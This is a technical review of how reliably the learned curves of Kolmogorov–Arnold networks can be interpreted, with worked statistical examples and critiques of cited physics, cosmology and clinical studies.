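This is a stricter test than physical plausibility. An expert may know that a curve should fall as the number of jets rises, but the two histograms also show how steeply it should fall and where it should level off.

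### Where the curves matched

Erdmann and colleagues plotted the comparison for five features with differently shaped distributions and large edge magnitudes. They estimated the likelihood ratio in histogram bins with at least 25 training events from each class. The learned curves resembled the ratios, though they noted that the curve for the additional jet's pseudorapidity differed in scale. They attributed such differences to correlations between features.

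The resemblance was judged by eye, without a measure of distance, and covers five of the 22 curves. Features with large magnitudes are also more likely to match, because they have the clearest signal. Still, the comparison supports the association claim better than a plausible shape alone would, because the histograms are computed from the data without using the network.

The simulation software already contains the known physics of top quarks, so a curve that agrees with that physics shows that the network recovered a pattern built into the simulation. The agreement is weaker evidence about nature, because real collisions could differ wherever the simulation is inaccurate.

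### A correct curve with the opposite slope

A mismatch with the likelihood ratio does not have to be an error either. Suppose two features have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with variance 1 in both classes and a correlation of 0.8. Single-top events average 1 higher on the first feature and 0.5 higher on the second. The best classifier is then a weighted sum of the features. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, state the general formula for the weights, the inverse covariance matrix times the difference in class means:

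$$w=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.5\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1-0.4\\0.5-0.8\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.67\\-0.83\end{pmatrix}$$

Each feature taken alone has a rising log-likelihood ratio, with slopes of 1 and 0.5. A perfectly trained one-layer KAN would still have a falling line for the second feature.

We can see why by comparing events with the same value of the first feature. Single-top events average 1 higher on that feature, so a single-top event is 1 lower relative to its class average than a pair event with the same value. With a correlation of 0.8, its second feature should then be 0.8 lower relative to its class average. The single-top average for the second feature is only 0.5 higher, so the single-top event's second feature should be 0.3 lower than the pair event's. When the first feature is equal, a high value of the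 second is therefore a sign of a pair event.

The best weights classify 71.2% of events correctly, and the first feature alone classifies 69.1%. Adding the two separate log-likelihood ratios classifies only 66.9% correctly, because the sum counts the shared information twice. A KAN whose curves matched the ratios exactly would therefore classify events less accurately than one that ignored the second feature.

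The second weight is proportional to 0.5 minus the correlation, so it changes sign at 0.5:

| Correlation | Best weights | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.67 and 1.33 | 77.7% |
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 71.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 69.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.67 and −0.83 | 71.2% |

Statisticians call this reversal suppression. It can occur without a strong correlation between the features if one is much weaker than the other. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) includes a mild case, in which the coefficient for word frequency leaned negative on its own and positive once a second predictor was added, though the positive value was too uncertain to count as an effect. The variance inflation factor, the usual check for correlated predictors, was only 1.10, where 1 means no correlation. It would be 2.8 in the Gaussian example.

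In the extreme case, a feature has no relation to the target and still gets a large weight. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest version, in which $x_1=s+d$ and $x_2=d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ a disturbance. Then $x_1-x_2$ recovers the signal exactly, and $x_2$ helps only by removing the disturbance from $x_1$.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their model, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 per gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The log-odds of diabetes are exactly additive and fall by 0.16 for each gram of carbohydrate. A patient with a reading of 140 almost certainly has diabetes after eating 20 grams, but has only about a 2% probability of diabetes after eating 100 grams.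 A one-layer KAN could learn this rule perfectly, and its falling curve would seem to show that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, warn that additive models in general can give importance to uninformative features in this way.

A curve therefore also depends on which other features are in the model. In the Gaussian example, removing the first feature changes the second one's best slope from −0.83 to 0.5. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for additive models of a numerical outcome. If a relevant feature is left out, the rest of the model also fits whatever part of that feature's effect it can predict. Two physicists with different feature lists could publish opposite curves for the same quantity,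 and both curves could be correct for their own models.

### Three answers for one feature

Some researchers try to correct for correlation, but the correction also changes what the slope means. One option is whitening, which transforms the features before training so that they are uncorrelated. In the Gaussian example, a common form of whitening replaces the second feature with $1.49x_2-0.75x_1$. This combination has the same average in both classes, so its best weight is zero. On image tasks with known answers, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues found that whitening often made explanations more accurate, but the benefit varied among the 16 explanation methods they tested.

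Another option is to leave the model alone and compute how each feature varies together with its output. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show that this method, the activation pattern, gives no importance to a feature that only cancels noise. With the covariances within each class, the Gaussian example gives

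$$1.67-0.8\times0.83=1.00,\qquad 0.8\times1.67-0.83=0.50$$

which are the original differences between the classes. Clark, Wilming and colleagues have extended activation patterns to additive models with curves.

The second feature thus has a slope of −0.83 in the model, zero after whitening and 0.5 in the activation pattern. The model's slope shows how the classifier uses the feature once it has the first one, while the activation pattern shows whether single-top events have higher values. The Higgs comparison puts two of these measures side by side, which is a good way to find features for which correlation matters.

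### Concurvity

With suppression there is still one correct curve, even if it is easy to misread. Related features can also leave the curve itself undetermined. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of functions $g_j$, not all zero on the data, and a constant $c$ with

$$c+g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_p(x_p)=0$$

for every example. Anyone can add these functions to a model's curves, in any multiple, without changing a single prediction on the data. In one of their tests, $x_1$ is a standard Gaussian variable, $x_2=|x_1|$, and the target equals $x_2$. A model can use a straight line for $x_2$, a V-shaped curve for $x_1$, or half of each. The ordinary correlation between the two features is zero, so a table of correlations, such as the one in the Higgs study, would not reveal the problem.

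Features do not have to be perfectly related to cause trouble. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong a curve can be when the true relation is additive and $\rho$ is below 1:

$$\text{squared error of the curve}\le\frac{\text{squared error of the predictions}}{1-\rho^2}$$

The prediction error excludes noise that no model could predict, and $\rho$ is the largest correlation between any function of the feature and any function of the other features. The factor is 2.8 for $\rho=0.8$, about 10 for 0.95 and about 50 for 0.99. A small prediction error is therefore reassuring for weakly related features, but it is weak evidence that a curve is accurate when the other features almost determine that curve's feature. The theorem covers numerical outcomes, but curves can cancel in the same way inside a sigmoid.

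The Higgs features include momenta of individual objects and quantities computed from several objects, so some features may be nearly predictable from the rest even if no two features are strongly correlated. Flexible models can also develop concurvity by chance, when their curves have enough freedom to match each other on the training examples. This is unlikely here, because each spline has only eight coefficients and there are 200,000 training events.

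Retraining a one-layer KAN from new seeds would be especially informative. Averaging the curves of two equally good models always gives a model with cross-entropy at least as good, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. All fully trained runs must therefore make the same predictions on the training data. If their curves differ by more than a constant, the cause is concurvity. The Higgs study does not compare curves across seeds.

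There is some evidence that additive curves are often stable in practice. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) fitted additive models to California house prices in four ways, including with neural networks and with collections of very small decision trees. The curves had the same profiles, although the trees produced steps and the networks produced smooth lines.

Siems and colleagues propose penalizing correlation between the curves' outputs. In the test with $|x_1|$, the penalty reduced that correlation from 0.92 to about zero with little loss of accuracy. When two features were identical, the penalized model arbitrarily kept one of them. Zhang and colleagues add that curves with uncorrelated outputs can still depend on each other nonlinearly, so each feature's contribution may remain unclear.

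The penalty can also work against a correct model. In the Gaussian example, the best contributions, $1.67x_1$ and $-0.83x_2$, have a correlation of −0.8. Changing the slopes of these lines cannot bring the correlation closer to zero, so a strong penalty would favour bending the lines or flattening one of them. Flattening the second would reduce accuracy by about two percentage points. A researcher who uses the penalty should check whether the error rises, because a rise may mean that the correlated curves were improving the predictions.

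### Importance scores that had to agree

Erdmann and colleagues also ranked the features by the average magnitude of their edge functions. The averages were largest for the number of electrons and muons, the number of jets, and features based on differences in direction along the beam. Some pair events contain two electrons or muons, which rarely happens in single-top events. The averages for angles around the beam were near zero.

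The study compared this ranking with two standard methods. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the events and measures how much worse the model performs. A Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when a feature's value is added, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added. The study reports, in one sentence and without figures, that both methods gave "similar patterns" and takes this as confirmation that the magnitudes capture feature importance.

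The agreement with Shapley values follows mostly from algebra. Di Cecco points out that for an additive model, the usual Shapley values coincide with the curves, even if the features are correlated. Each value equals $\phi_j(x_j)$ minus the curve's average, provided the calculation uses the sum before the sigmoid. The average size of a feature's Shapley values is then the magnitude of its centred curve. The two rankings could differ mainly because a KAN's curves need not be centred, and an added constant changes a curve's magnitude but not its influence.

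Permutation importance is calculated separately, but from the same model. Wilming and colleagues derived its value for two correlated Gaussian features, only the first of which differs between the classes. The second still gets a positive score because the best classifier uses it to cancel noise, so shuffling it makes the predictions worse. All three methods can therefore rate a feature as important when it has no relation to the target. Their agreement supports the response claim, that the model relies on the feature, but adds nothing to the comparison with the histograms.

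### What the readable model costs

The one-layer KAN classified 81.5% of validation events correctly, about 1.5 percentage points less than KANs of shape [22, 45, 1] and [22, 10, 5, 2, 1]. The difference looks larger in the share of background events let through, which is the measure that matters for a search. With the threshold set to keep 70% of single-top events, the one-layer KAN let through one pair event in 11.4, a third more background than the [22, 45, 1] KAN, which let through one in 15.2. A multilayer perceptron with only eight hidden nodes also did better, letting through one in 12.9.

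Part of the gap probably comes from information that no sum of single-feature curves can capture. The combined momentum of the two photons across the beam has almost the same distribution in both classes, but its correlations with other features differ. Suppose two Gaussian features have the same averages and variances in both classes, with a correlation of 0.8 among single-top events and −0.8 among pair events. The log-likelihood ratio is then $4.44\,x_1x_2$, and the sign of the product alone classifies 79.5% of events correctly. The best additive model has two flat curves and is right half the time. A flat curve in a one-layer KAN therefore means that the feature adds nothing to a sum, but it may still help in combination with other features. This could be true of the angles around the beam, since the angle between two particles depends on both of their directions.

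Deeper KANs can use such combinations, but their curves are harder to read. The [22, 45, 1] network has 1,035 curves, and the largest network in the study, [22, 45, 10, 5, 2, 1], has 1,502. Erdmann and colleagues call the [22, 45, 1] diagram difficult for humans to interpret. They plotted first-layer curves from a smaller [22, 3, 1] network, which has 69 curves in total, including three first-layer curves for each feature. The plotted curves clearly differed from the likelihood ratios and from the one-layer network's curves.

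They see this mismatch as a sign that deeper networks learn more abstract representations. They may be right, but the evidence is weak, because there is no reason to expect a first-layer curve in a deep KAN to match a likelihood ratio. Even if the whole network computed the exact sum of the ratios, its first-layer curves could be stretched, flipped or split among the three nodes. It would be fairer to compare the likelihood ratios with the whole network's response to each feature.

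How much accuracy an additive model loses also depends on the data. In Di Cecco's tests on six datasets, restricting the model to a sum of curves raised the squared error on California house prices by about 35%, largely because the effect of latitude depends on longitude. On three smaller datasets the best additive model beat the unrestricted network, and on concrete strength it halved the error. The restriction helps prevent overfitting when there are a few thousand noisy examples or fewer. The Higgs study had 200,000 training events and could simulate more, so its one-layer KAN is unlikely to benefit much from this protection against overfitting.

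Di Cecco's method also offers a compromise between one layer and several. It takes two examples, swaps the value of one feature between them and computes

$$Q=f(x)-f(x')-f(\tilde x')+f(\tilde x)$$

where $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the original examples and $x'$ and $\tilde x'$ are the same examples after the swap. For an additive model, $Q$ is always zero. For the product $x_1x_2$, it is the difference in $x_1$ times the difference in $x_2$. The average of $Q^2$ therefore measures how much a feature interacts with the rest, and training can penalize it. On the house prices, a light penalty removed 91% of the interaction in a small network and raised the squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Applied to the output of a deep KAN before the sigmoid, the same measurement would show which of the 22 features physicists can still read from a single response curve.

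## The early-universe radio signal: curves that change with retraining

The Higgs study did not check whether retraining would change its curves. In a cosmology paper, *The Wrath of KAN*, Dorigo Jones, Reyes and colleagues (2025) trained the same deep KAN 20 times on each of two datasets. The network's accuracy barely changed between runs, but they report that its curves can change.

### An emulator for slow simulations

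Hydrogen in the early universe emitted and absorbed radio waves with a wavelength of 21 centimetres, which cosmic expansion has since stretched to between about 1 and 11 metres. The strength of this signal at each frequency, averaged over the whole sky, depends on when the first stars formed and how strongly they heated the gas. Astronomers want to infer this by comparing a measured signal with simulated ones, but a single fit can take a million or more simulations, so they use emulators, fast models that learn to reproduce a simulation's output.

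The emulator 21cmKAN takes seven or eight astrophysical parameters, depending on the simulation, and predicts the signal at about 450 frequencies. It has three hidden layers of 44, 44 and 71 nodes, and each spline has seven grid intervals. With seven inputs and 451 outputs, the network has 37,389 edge functions, 308 of them in the first layer.

Dorigo Jones and colleagues trained it on 24,562 signals from one simulation, 21cmGEM, and on 23,896 from another, ARES. On 1,704 test signals from 21cmGEM, the average error was 0.25% of the signal's amplitude and varied by about 0.03 percentage points between runs. For ARES, the average error was 0.86%. The most accurate earlier emulator had an error of 0.22% on the 21cmGEM signals, but took about 75 times as long to train.

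### Reading sensitivity from the first layer

For each parameter, Dorigo Jones and colleagues plotted the 44 first-layer curves and their sum. They took tall, strongly varying curves as a sign that the signal is sensitive to the parameter. For 21cmGEM, the efficiency of star formation, the minimum circular velocity of star-forming halos and the X-ray efficiency had the largest curves, and these were large in all 20 runs. The distance that ionizing radiation travels had small curves. Earlier analyses without KANs had ranked these parameters the same way.

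The researchers also used one trained emulator to fit a simulated signal with added noise. The fit narrowed down the parameters with large curves and left those with small curves uncertain. The fit is better evidence than the curves because it uses the whole network, though the result depends on the signal. In a fit to another signal with five times the noise, the emulator did not recover the X-ray efficiency well. The true efficiency was 0.00065, on a range from 0.000001 to 1,000, so X-rays probably had little effect on that signal.

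Dorigo Jones and colleagues warn that the curves and their coefficients can change between runs, because training often ends in different local minima, and that this "may preclude direct connections" between the curves and physical equations. They also read a curve's peak as marking parameter values with a greater impact on the signal. That reading calls for caution too. A curve is flat at its peak, so a small change in the parameter there has almost no effect through that edge.

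### The same function or a different one

As with the known formulas, two runs can differ harmlessly in the order of their nodes and in the scale and sign of the curves that feed each node. Suppose $x$ and $y$ vary independently around zero by equal amounts, and two runs learn these first-layer curves:

| | Curves into node 1 | Curves into node 2 | Sum for $x$ | Sum for $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
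| Run A | $3x$ and $4y$ | $4x$ and $-3y$ | $7x$ | $y$ |
| Run B | $-8x$ and $6y$ | $6x$ and $8y$ | $-2x$ | $14y$ |

Run B has the same nodes as run A in the opposite order, with every curve doubled and the sign of one node reversed. The outer curves compensate for these changes, so both networks compute the same function. Yet summing each parameter's curves makes $x$ look seven times as influential as $y$ in run A, and the reverse in run B. A KAN never computes these sums, because each node adds curves from different parameters.

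The sizes of the individual curves are more reliable in this example, since $x$ and $y$ have equal totals in both runs. This may be why the large curves in 21cmKAN stayed large over 20 runs. But if training stretches some nodes more than others, the sizes can change too.

To remove the harmless differences, a researcher can align the two networks. The first step is to centre every curve and divide all the curves into a node by one common factor, so that their squared sizes add up to 1, as Liu, Chatzi and Lai do in their uniqueness result. Then each node $a$ in one run gets a match score with each node $b$ in the other:

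$$m_{ab}=\sum_j \mathbb{E}\left[\psi^A_{aj}(x_j)\,\psi^B_{bj}(x_j)\right]$$

The score is 1 for identical nodes and −1 for mirror images. In the example, node 1 of run A scores 1 with node 2 of run B, node 2 of run A scores −1 with node 1 of run B, and the other two pairs score 0. The researcher chooses the pairing with the largest total absolute score, then flips one node in each pair that has a negative score. A layer of 44 nodes has about $10^{54}$ possible orders, but standard matching algorithms find the best pairing quickly. Deeper networks must be matched layer by layer, with each change carried over into the next layer's curves.

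If the aligned curves agree, the runs differed only in harmless ways. If they disagree, the networks may still compute the same function, because it can be divided among the nodes in different ways. Giving both networks the same inputs, varying one parameter at a time and comparing the feature responses would settle whether they do. At 3.7 milliseconds per prediction, tracing 100 points for each of seven parameters in all 20 runs would take less than a minute.

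For 21cmGEM, two runs that each differ from the simulation by 0.25% on average can differ from each other by at most about 0.5% on average. All 20 runs therefore learned nearly the same function on the test signals. Any large differences between their curves mostly reflect different ways to compute that function, which can arise when training ends in different local minima. The ARES runs may disagree more, because each run's largest error averaged 5.3%. On a few signals, two runs could differ by over 10%.

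Two training runs may predict nearly the same signal but disagree about how it responds to a particular parameter. If a parameter changes the signal by less than 0.5%, the runs could disagree about its whole effect. Two of the 21cmGEM parameters, which describe the X-ray spectrum, take only a few distinct values in the data, so the runs could differ between those values without affecting the test error. Running the simulation at a few new points would settle such cases.

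Some runs do learn a different function. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) compares 468 seeds for a KAN with several hundred for a multilayer perceptron. Some KAN seeds led to very large validation errors, while the perceptron's errors varied much less. A researcher should therefore compare the runs' errors before aligning their curves.

### Stable for the wrong reason

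Curves can also look alike in every run because of how the network is set up. Dorigo Jones and colleagues note that the first three bumps of each spline are zero across the whole range of every parameter, and they attribute this to learned coefficients near zero. But the bumps are fixed before training and the coefficients only multiply them, so small coefficients cannot explain why the bumps themselves are zero. This pattern would be expected if the grid ran from −1 to 1 while the inputs were scaled from 0 to 1. Three of the ten bumps would then lie entirely below zero, where no data could move their coefficients from the starting value of zero. This would happen in every run and have no physical meaning. It would also leave each curve with three and a half useful grid intervals instead of seven.

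A trained curve's shape can also depend on its shape before training. In *Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, Čadež, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a KAN with polynomial edge functions on 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 images of handwritten digits, using the same seed each time. Several curves kept their main shape through training. When the researchers ignored the curves' signs and scaled them to equal height, the curves in each layer followed a common shape. In a KAN with a different kind of edge function, the curves varied widely on the same task. The common shape therefore came at least partly from the choice of polynomials rather than from the digits.

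Comparing trained curves with untrained ones can expose this problem. In *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026), a library of six simple functions matched 93 to 97% of the most active trained edges. It also matched about 63% of edges in untrained networks, so much of this apparent simplicity was there before training.

Repeated training runs can produce networks of similar size even if they keep different edges or learn curves with different shapes. In the airfoil models of Bagrow and Bongard, the middle half of the runs kept between 24.25 and 26 of the 30 edges. For concrete strength, the range was 58 to 63.75 of 448 edges.

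### Dark matter maps averaged over several runs

Dorigo Jones and colleagues avoid reading equations from their curves, but Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) draw physical conclusions from a KAN in *An Interpretable AI Framework to Disentangle Self-Interacting and Cold Dark Matter*. Cold dark matter particles hardly collide with one another, but in a rival theory dark matter particles collide at a rate that depends on their cross-section, measured in cm²/g. Huang and colleagues trained a convolutional KAN (CKAN), which slides a small grid of learned curves across an image, on maps of total mass, stellar mass and X-ray emission from simulated galaxy clusters. They trained it to recognize cross-sections of 0, 0.1 and 1. The CKAN classified about 80% of clusters correctly with 14,208 parameters, and a conventional network with 13.5 million did slightly better.

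They conclude that as the cross-section grows, the centre of the dark matter moves further from the centre of the cluster and the heated core expands. They did not draw either conclusion from a plotted curve. Although they describe a symbolic decomposition of the network, they used numerical differentiation to score each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would alter a class's predicted probability. The DeepMind team scored the knot invariants in much the same way.

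The same calculation works for any neural network that classifies images and does not use the KAN's readable curves. Because it describes the whole network, stretching or flipping the curves does not affect the scores, so Huang and colleagues could meaningfully average the scores over training runs with several seeds. But they report neither the number of runs nor how much the scores varied between them, so a reader cannot tell whether each run supports the conclusions.

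The larger problem is how the maps are interpreted. A high score means that the classification is sensitive to that place, which need not contain much mass. Huang and colleagues nevertheless read the maps as showing density, and they attribute higher values to the upper left of the centre to an offset between the dark matter and the cluster. Real offsets can point in any direction, so averaging over many clusters should blur them into a symmetric spot. Huang and colleagues also rotated images during training. The lean to the upper left is therefore more likely to come from the network or the image processing.

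They could test this by turning every test image upside down and recalculating the maps. If the lean stayed at the upper left, it would come from the network. They could test the physical claim by measuring the offset directly in the simulated mass maps, without a network. Their main support for both conclusions is qualitative agreement with theory.

The other result is that the CKAN recognizes collisions reliably only above a minimum cross-section, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. This result has better support because it rests partly on predictions for clusters left out of training. The network often mistook clusters at 0.1 for cold dark matter, but it estimated the cross-section of unseen clusters at 0.3 to within about 0.01. The threshold describes what this network can detect in these images, not a property of dark matter.

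### Consistent for one network

In *TabKAN*, Eslamian, Aghaei and Cheng (2025) apply several kinds of KAN to tables of data such as credit applications. They argue that KANs provide "consistent functional mappings", whereas explanations from SHAP and LIME can vary when the inputs are perturbed. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model to random variations of a single example.

For one trained network, an edge function is an exact part of the calculation, and plotting it again gives the same curve. LIME may give a different answer for each random sample, though larger samples reduce that variation. Exact Shapley values with a fixed reference dataset have no such variation.

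Retraining can reverse how a curve compares with the Shapley values. If a new run flips a node, the curve turns upside down, but the Shapley values stay the same because they depend only on the function the network computes. Eslamian and colleagues trained each model with ten seeds to allow for variation in accuracy, but they do not report whether the curves agreed across seeds. Their results therefore support their claim of consistency only within a single trained network.

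They also rank features by the absolute size of their coefficients. In tests on a few datasets, models restricted to the top features from this ranking were more accurate than models restricted to SHAP's top features. The ranking is therefore useful for selecting features, but these tests do not show that it would stay the same after retraining. In *Intrinsic and Post-hoc Interpretability of Gaussian-Based Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, De Luca and Di Nardo compared the two kinds of ranking on house prices. Both rankings put income and latitude at the top and population at the bottom, but they ordered the middle differently. De Luca and Di Nardo explain that coefficients measure how strongly the first layer encodes a feature, while SHAP measures the feature's effect on the final output.

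### Bayesian KANs and error bands

A band around each curve could show how uncertain it is. Bayesian KANs aim to learn a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. *Uncertainty Quantification for Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) describes earlier versions that put distributions on the spline coefficients or treat each edge function as a random smooth curve (a Gaussian process).

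Such bands can be hard to interpret because a complete distribution would include both a curve and its mirror image. Approximate methods may capture only one of the two and produce a narrow band around it. That band would describe the uncertainty within one version of the network, and a new run might produce the other version.

*Bayesian Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (Bayesian-KANs)* (Hassan, 2024) describes splines with random coefficients, but the model tested on medical data has three hidden layers with a fixed nonlinear function. The paper gives intervals for predictions and scores, not for curves. For diabetes, it reports an accuracy of 80.1%, with a 95% interval of 78 to 82%. Sampling error alone would give a wider interval, about 77 to 83%, even if all 768 patients had been in the test set.

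Researchers can also retrain on resampled data and use the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. *Model Risk in Machine-Learning Distributional IV Estimation* (2025) tests this with KANs that help estimate a treatment effect in simulated data. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only 36 to 50% of the time. These intervals are for the estimated effect, not the KANs' curves, but they show that the spread across retrained models can greatly understate the error. If all the runs share a bias, for example because the grid is too coarse, their curves can agree closely and still be wrong.

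## Tumour and clinical data: checking curves against medical knowledge

A curve that stays the same when the network is retrained can still be wrong, so medical researchers also compare curves with what doctors know. Akazan and Mbingui (2025), in *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, made this comparison for a KAN that classifies breast tumours as malignant or benign. For one feature, the network's malignancy score falls where a doctor would expect it to be highest.

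The data are the 569 samples that Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian (1995) describe in *Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)*. Doctors drew cells from breast lumps with a fine needle, and software measured ten properties of the cell nuclei in a digital image of each sample. According to the dataset's description on RDocumentation, each property has a mean, a standard error and a "worst" value (the mean of the three largest), which makes 30 features. "Concave points" is the number of stretches of a nucleus's outline that curve inwards.

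### Two plots of one feature

The KAN has 61 hidden nodes, so each feature has 61 first-layer curves, but Akazan and Mbingui plot a single first-layer response for each. The response for mean concave points is V-shaped, most negative near the centre of the feature's range and positive at both ends.

Their second plot shows the logit for the malignant class, the score that the network converts into a probability. They ran the whole network while varying only mean concave points around a reference input. The logit starts moderately negative, peaks near the middle and drops sharply at high values.

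A downward-sloping outer curve is enough to reconcile the V in one plot with the peak in the other. If the V rises from −1 at the centre to 1 at both ends, and the outer curve multiplies by −2, the logit is 2 at the centre and −2 at the ends. The actual peak is lopsided, probably because the feature reaches the output through many nodes, each with its own outer curve.

A reader who took the first-layer plots to show each feature's effect would be wrong about the other two plotted features as well. For radius error, which reflects how much the size of the nuclei varies, the first-layer response is also V-shaped, but the logit rises almost steadily. For worst concave points, the first-layer response falls, while the logit rises and then levels off.

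### Why the score might drop

Doctors would expect the score to rise with mean concave points. Street's *Toward Automated Cancer Diagnosis* describes how oncologists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used to rate nine cell features by eye from 1 to 10, with higher numbers for a higher chance of malignancy. Mean concave points is also higher on average in malignant samples (0.088) than in benign ones (0.026). The highest value in the data, 0.20, is 11 benign standard deviations above the benign average, so a sample with that value is very unlikely to be benign.

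How serious the drop is depends on what range the plot's normalized horizontal axis covers. If the axis covers the full range of the data, its middle is at 0.10, just above the malignant average, and the drop affects only the sparse upper tail. If the axis ends one standard deviation above the overall average, its right edge is at 0.088, and the drop affects typical malignant samples.

The way the researchers drew the curve could also have caused the drop. A property's worst value is the average of its three largest measurements, so it can never be lower than the property's mean. For concave points, the average sample has a worst value of 0.115. If the reference input was an average sample, every point on the curve with a mean above 0.115 describes an image that cannot exist.

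Overlap between measurements is another possible cause. In *Nuclear feature extraction for breast tumor diagnosis* (1993), Street, Wolberg and Mangasarian reached 97% accuracy with only mean texture, worst area and worst smoothness. None of these measures concave points, so the 30 features must contain much of the same information. If worst concave points already pushes the score up, the network may use mean concave points to correct the score downwards, as with the suppressed feature in the Higgs section.

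Finally, the pattern could be real. Among tumours that are alike in the other 29 measurements, those with more concave nuclei might more often be benign. Four tests would help to separate these explanations:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic combinations of features | Raise the feature slightly in real samples that already have high values | The score does not fall |
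| Too few samples at the top | Retrain with new seeds and resampled data | The drop changes size or disappears |
| Overlap with related measurements | Retrain without the other concavity features | The drop becomes a rise |
| A real pattern | Repeat the analysis on samples from another hospital | The drop persists in real samples |

Akazan and Mbingui treat the peak as a finding about the model. They write that "the KAN regards" tumours with intermediate concavity as the most suspicious, without claiming that these tumours are the most dangerous. They bring in medical knowledge only where it supports the curves, saying that the pattern for the two features whose scores rise agrees with radiological criteria or practice.

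The comparison is also doubtful because radiologists judge the outline of a whole tumour on a scan, whereas these features describe single nuclei seen under a microscope. Akazan and Mbingui report no check by a pathologist, and their stability tests cover which features the method selects, not the shapes of the curves.

### Additive models for clinicians

*Interpretable Clinical Classification with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Almodóvar, Apellániz and colleagues, 2025) presents two models based on logistic regression, a standard model in clinical research that converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. Logistic-KAN replaces the weighted sum with a KAN, which may have several layers. The Kolmogorov–Arnold Additive Model (KAAM) is a one-layer KAN, so each curve is a feature's whole contribution to the logit of one class, and clinicians need only one plot per feature to read the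 model.

They tested both models on six datasets, using 1,000 patients from each of the five larger ones. The table also gives the AUC, which for two classes is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Data | Classes | Accuracy, Logistic-KAN / KAAM | AUC, logistic regression / Logistic-KAN / KAAM |
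|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 2 | 84% / 82% | 0.89 / 0.91 / 0.90 |
| Diabetes, survey | 3 | 82% / 82% | 0.70 / 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Diabetes, 130 hospitals | 3 | 51% / 55% | 0.53 / 0.49 / 0.53 |
| Obesity level | 7 | 98% / 95% | 0.92 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Obesity, yes or no | 2 | 100% / 100% | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 97% / 96% | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 |

The KANs had a clearly higher AUC than logistic regression only when predicting the seven obesity levels. Accuracy is a poor measure for heart disease because only 9.4% of people in the data have it, so a model that always predicted "no" would be about 91% accurate. KAAM found 86% of the cases, but about two thirds of the people it flagged did not have heart disease.

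The breast cancer data are probably the Wisconsin samples again. Almodóvar and colleagues credit the data to a cancer genome project and describe the features as clinical and genomic, but the 569 cases, the 30 features and the 62.74% share of the larger class all match the Wisconsin data exactly. If so, a reader could mistake a curve for cell shape for one about a gene.

For heart disease, symbolic fitting turned the KAAM into a short formula. A past stroke adds 0.82 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of heart disease by 2.3. Being male multiplies them by 4.1 and smoking by 1.2. Almodóvar and colleagues say the effect of stroke is consistent with clinical expectations and that age is known to be a good predictor. They discuss the direction and importance of effects but don't check their sizes, and they report no evaluation by clinicians. A cardiologist might well ask why sex matters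 so much more than smoking in the formula.

Checking a curve against medical knowledge can miss even a wrong description of its shape. Almodóvar and colleagues describe age as increasing the risk beyond a certain threshold, but their formula has no such threshold. Age's contribution to the logit rises by 1.40 between two and one standard deviations below the average age, by another 1.69 up to the average, and by 0.97 over the next standard deviation, then hardly at all. Plausibility alone would not reveal the mismatch, because a late rise and an early rise that levels off both sound medically reasonable.

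The hospital diabetes data are a stronger warning. KAAM's AUC is 0.53, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.60, so the model may be no better than guessing. Almodóvar and colleagues nevertheless use it to demonstrate their plots, and they call the influence of insulin and age clinically meaningful. They also say that higher values of glipizide, a diabetes drug, increase the risk of class 0. This "risk" is probably the chance of not being readmitted, because the class shares of 54%, 35% and 11% match the readmission labels in the public dataset, where 54% of patients did not return to hospital.

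They take the similar importance rankings for training and test patients as a sign that the model generalizes well. But each ranking measures how much the curves' outputs vary between patients, so the same curves applied to similar patients give similar rankings whether or not the predictions are right. *Are Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs) Suitable for Imbalanced Data Classification?* (2025) makes the related point that a network that failed on a protein dataset had a curve as readable as any other.

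### Survival curves read in both directions

Knottenbelt, McGough and colleagues (2025), in *CoxKAN*, apply KANs to survival data, which record how long patients live or stay free of disease. They model the hazard, the rate at which the event occurs at time $t$ among patients who have not yet had it:

$$h(t,x)=h_0(t)\,e^{\theta(x)}$$

The baseline $h_0$ is the same for every patient. The standard Cox model computes $\theta$ as a weighted sum of the patient's features, while CoxKAN computes it with a KAN. *SurvKAN* (2026), which presents a later survival model, points out that CoxKAN inherits the Cox model's proportional-hazards assumption. CoxKAN would therefore assign a single effect, constant over time, to a treatment that is dangerous at first and helpful later.

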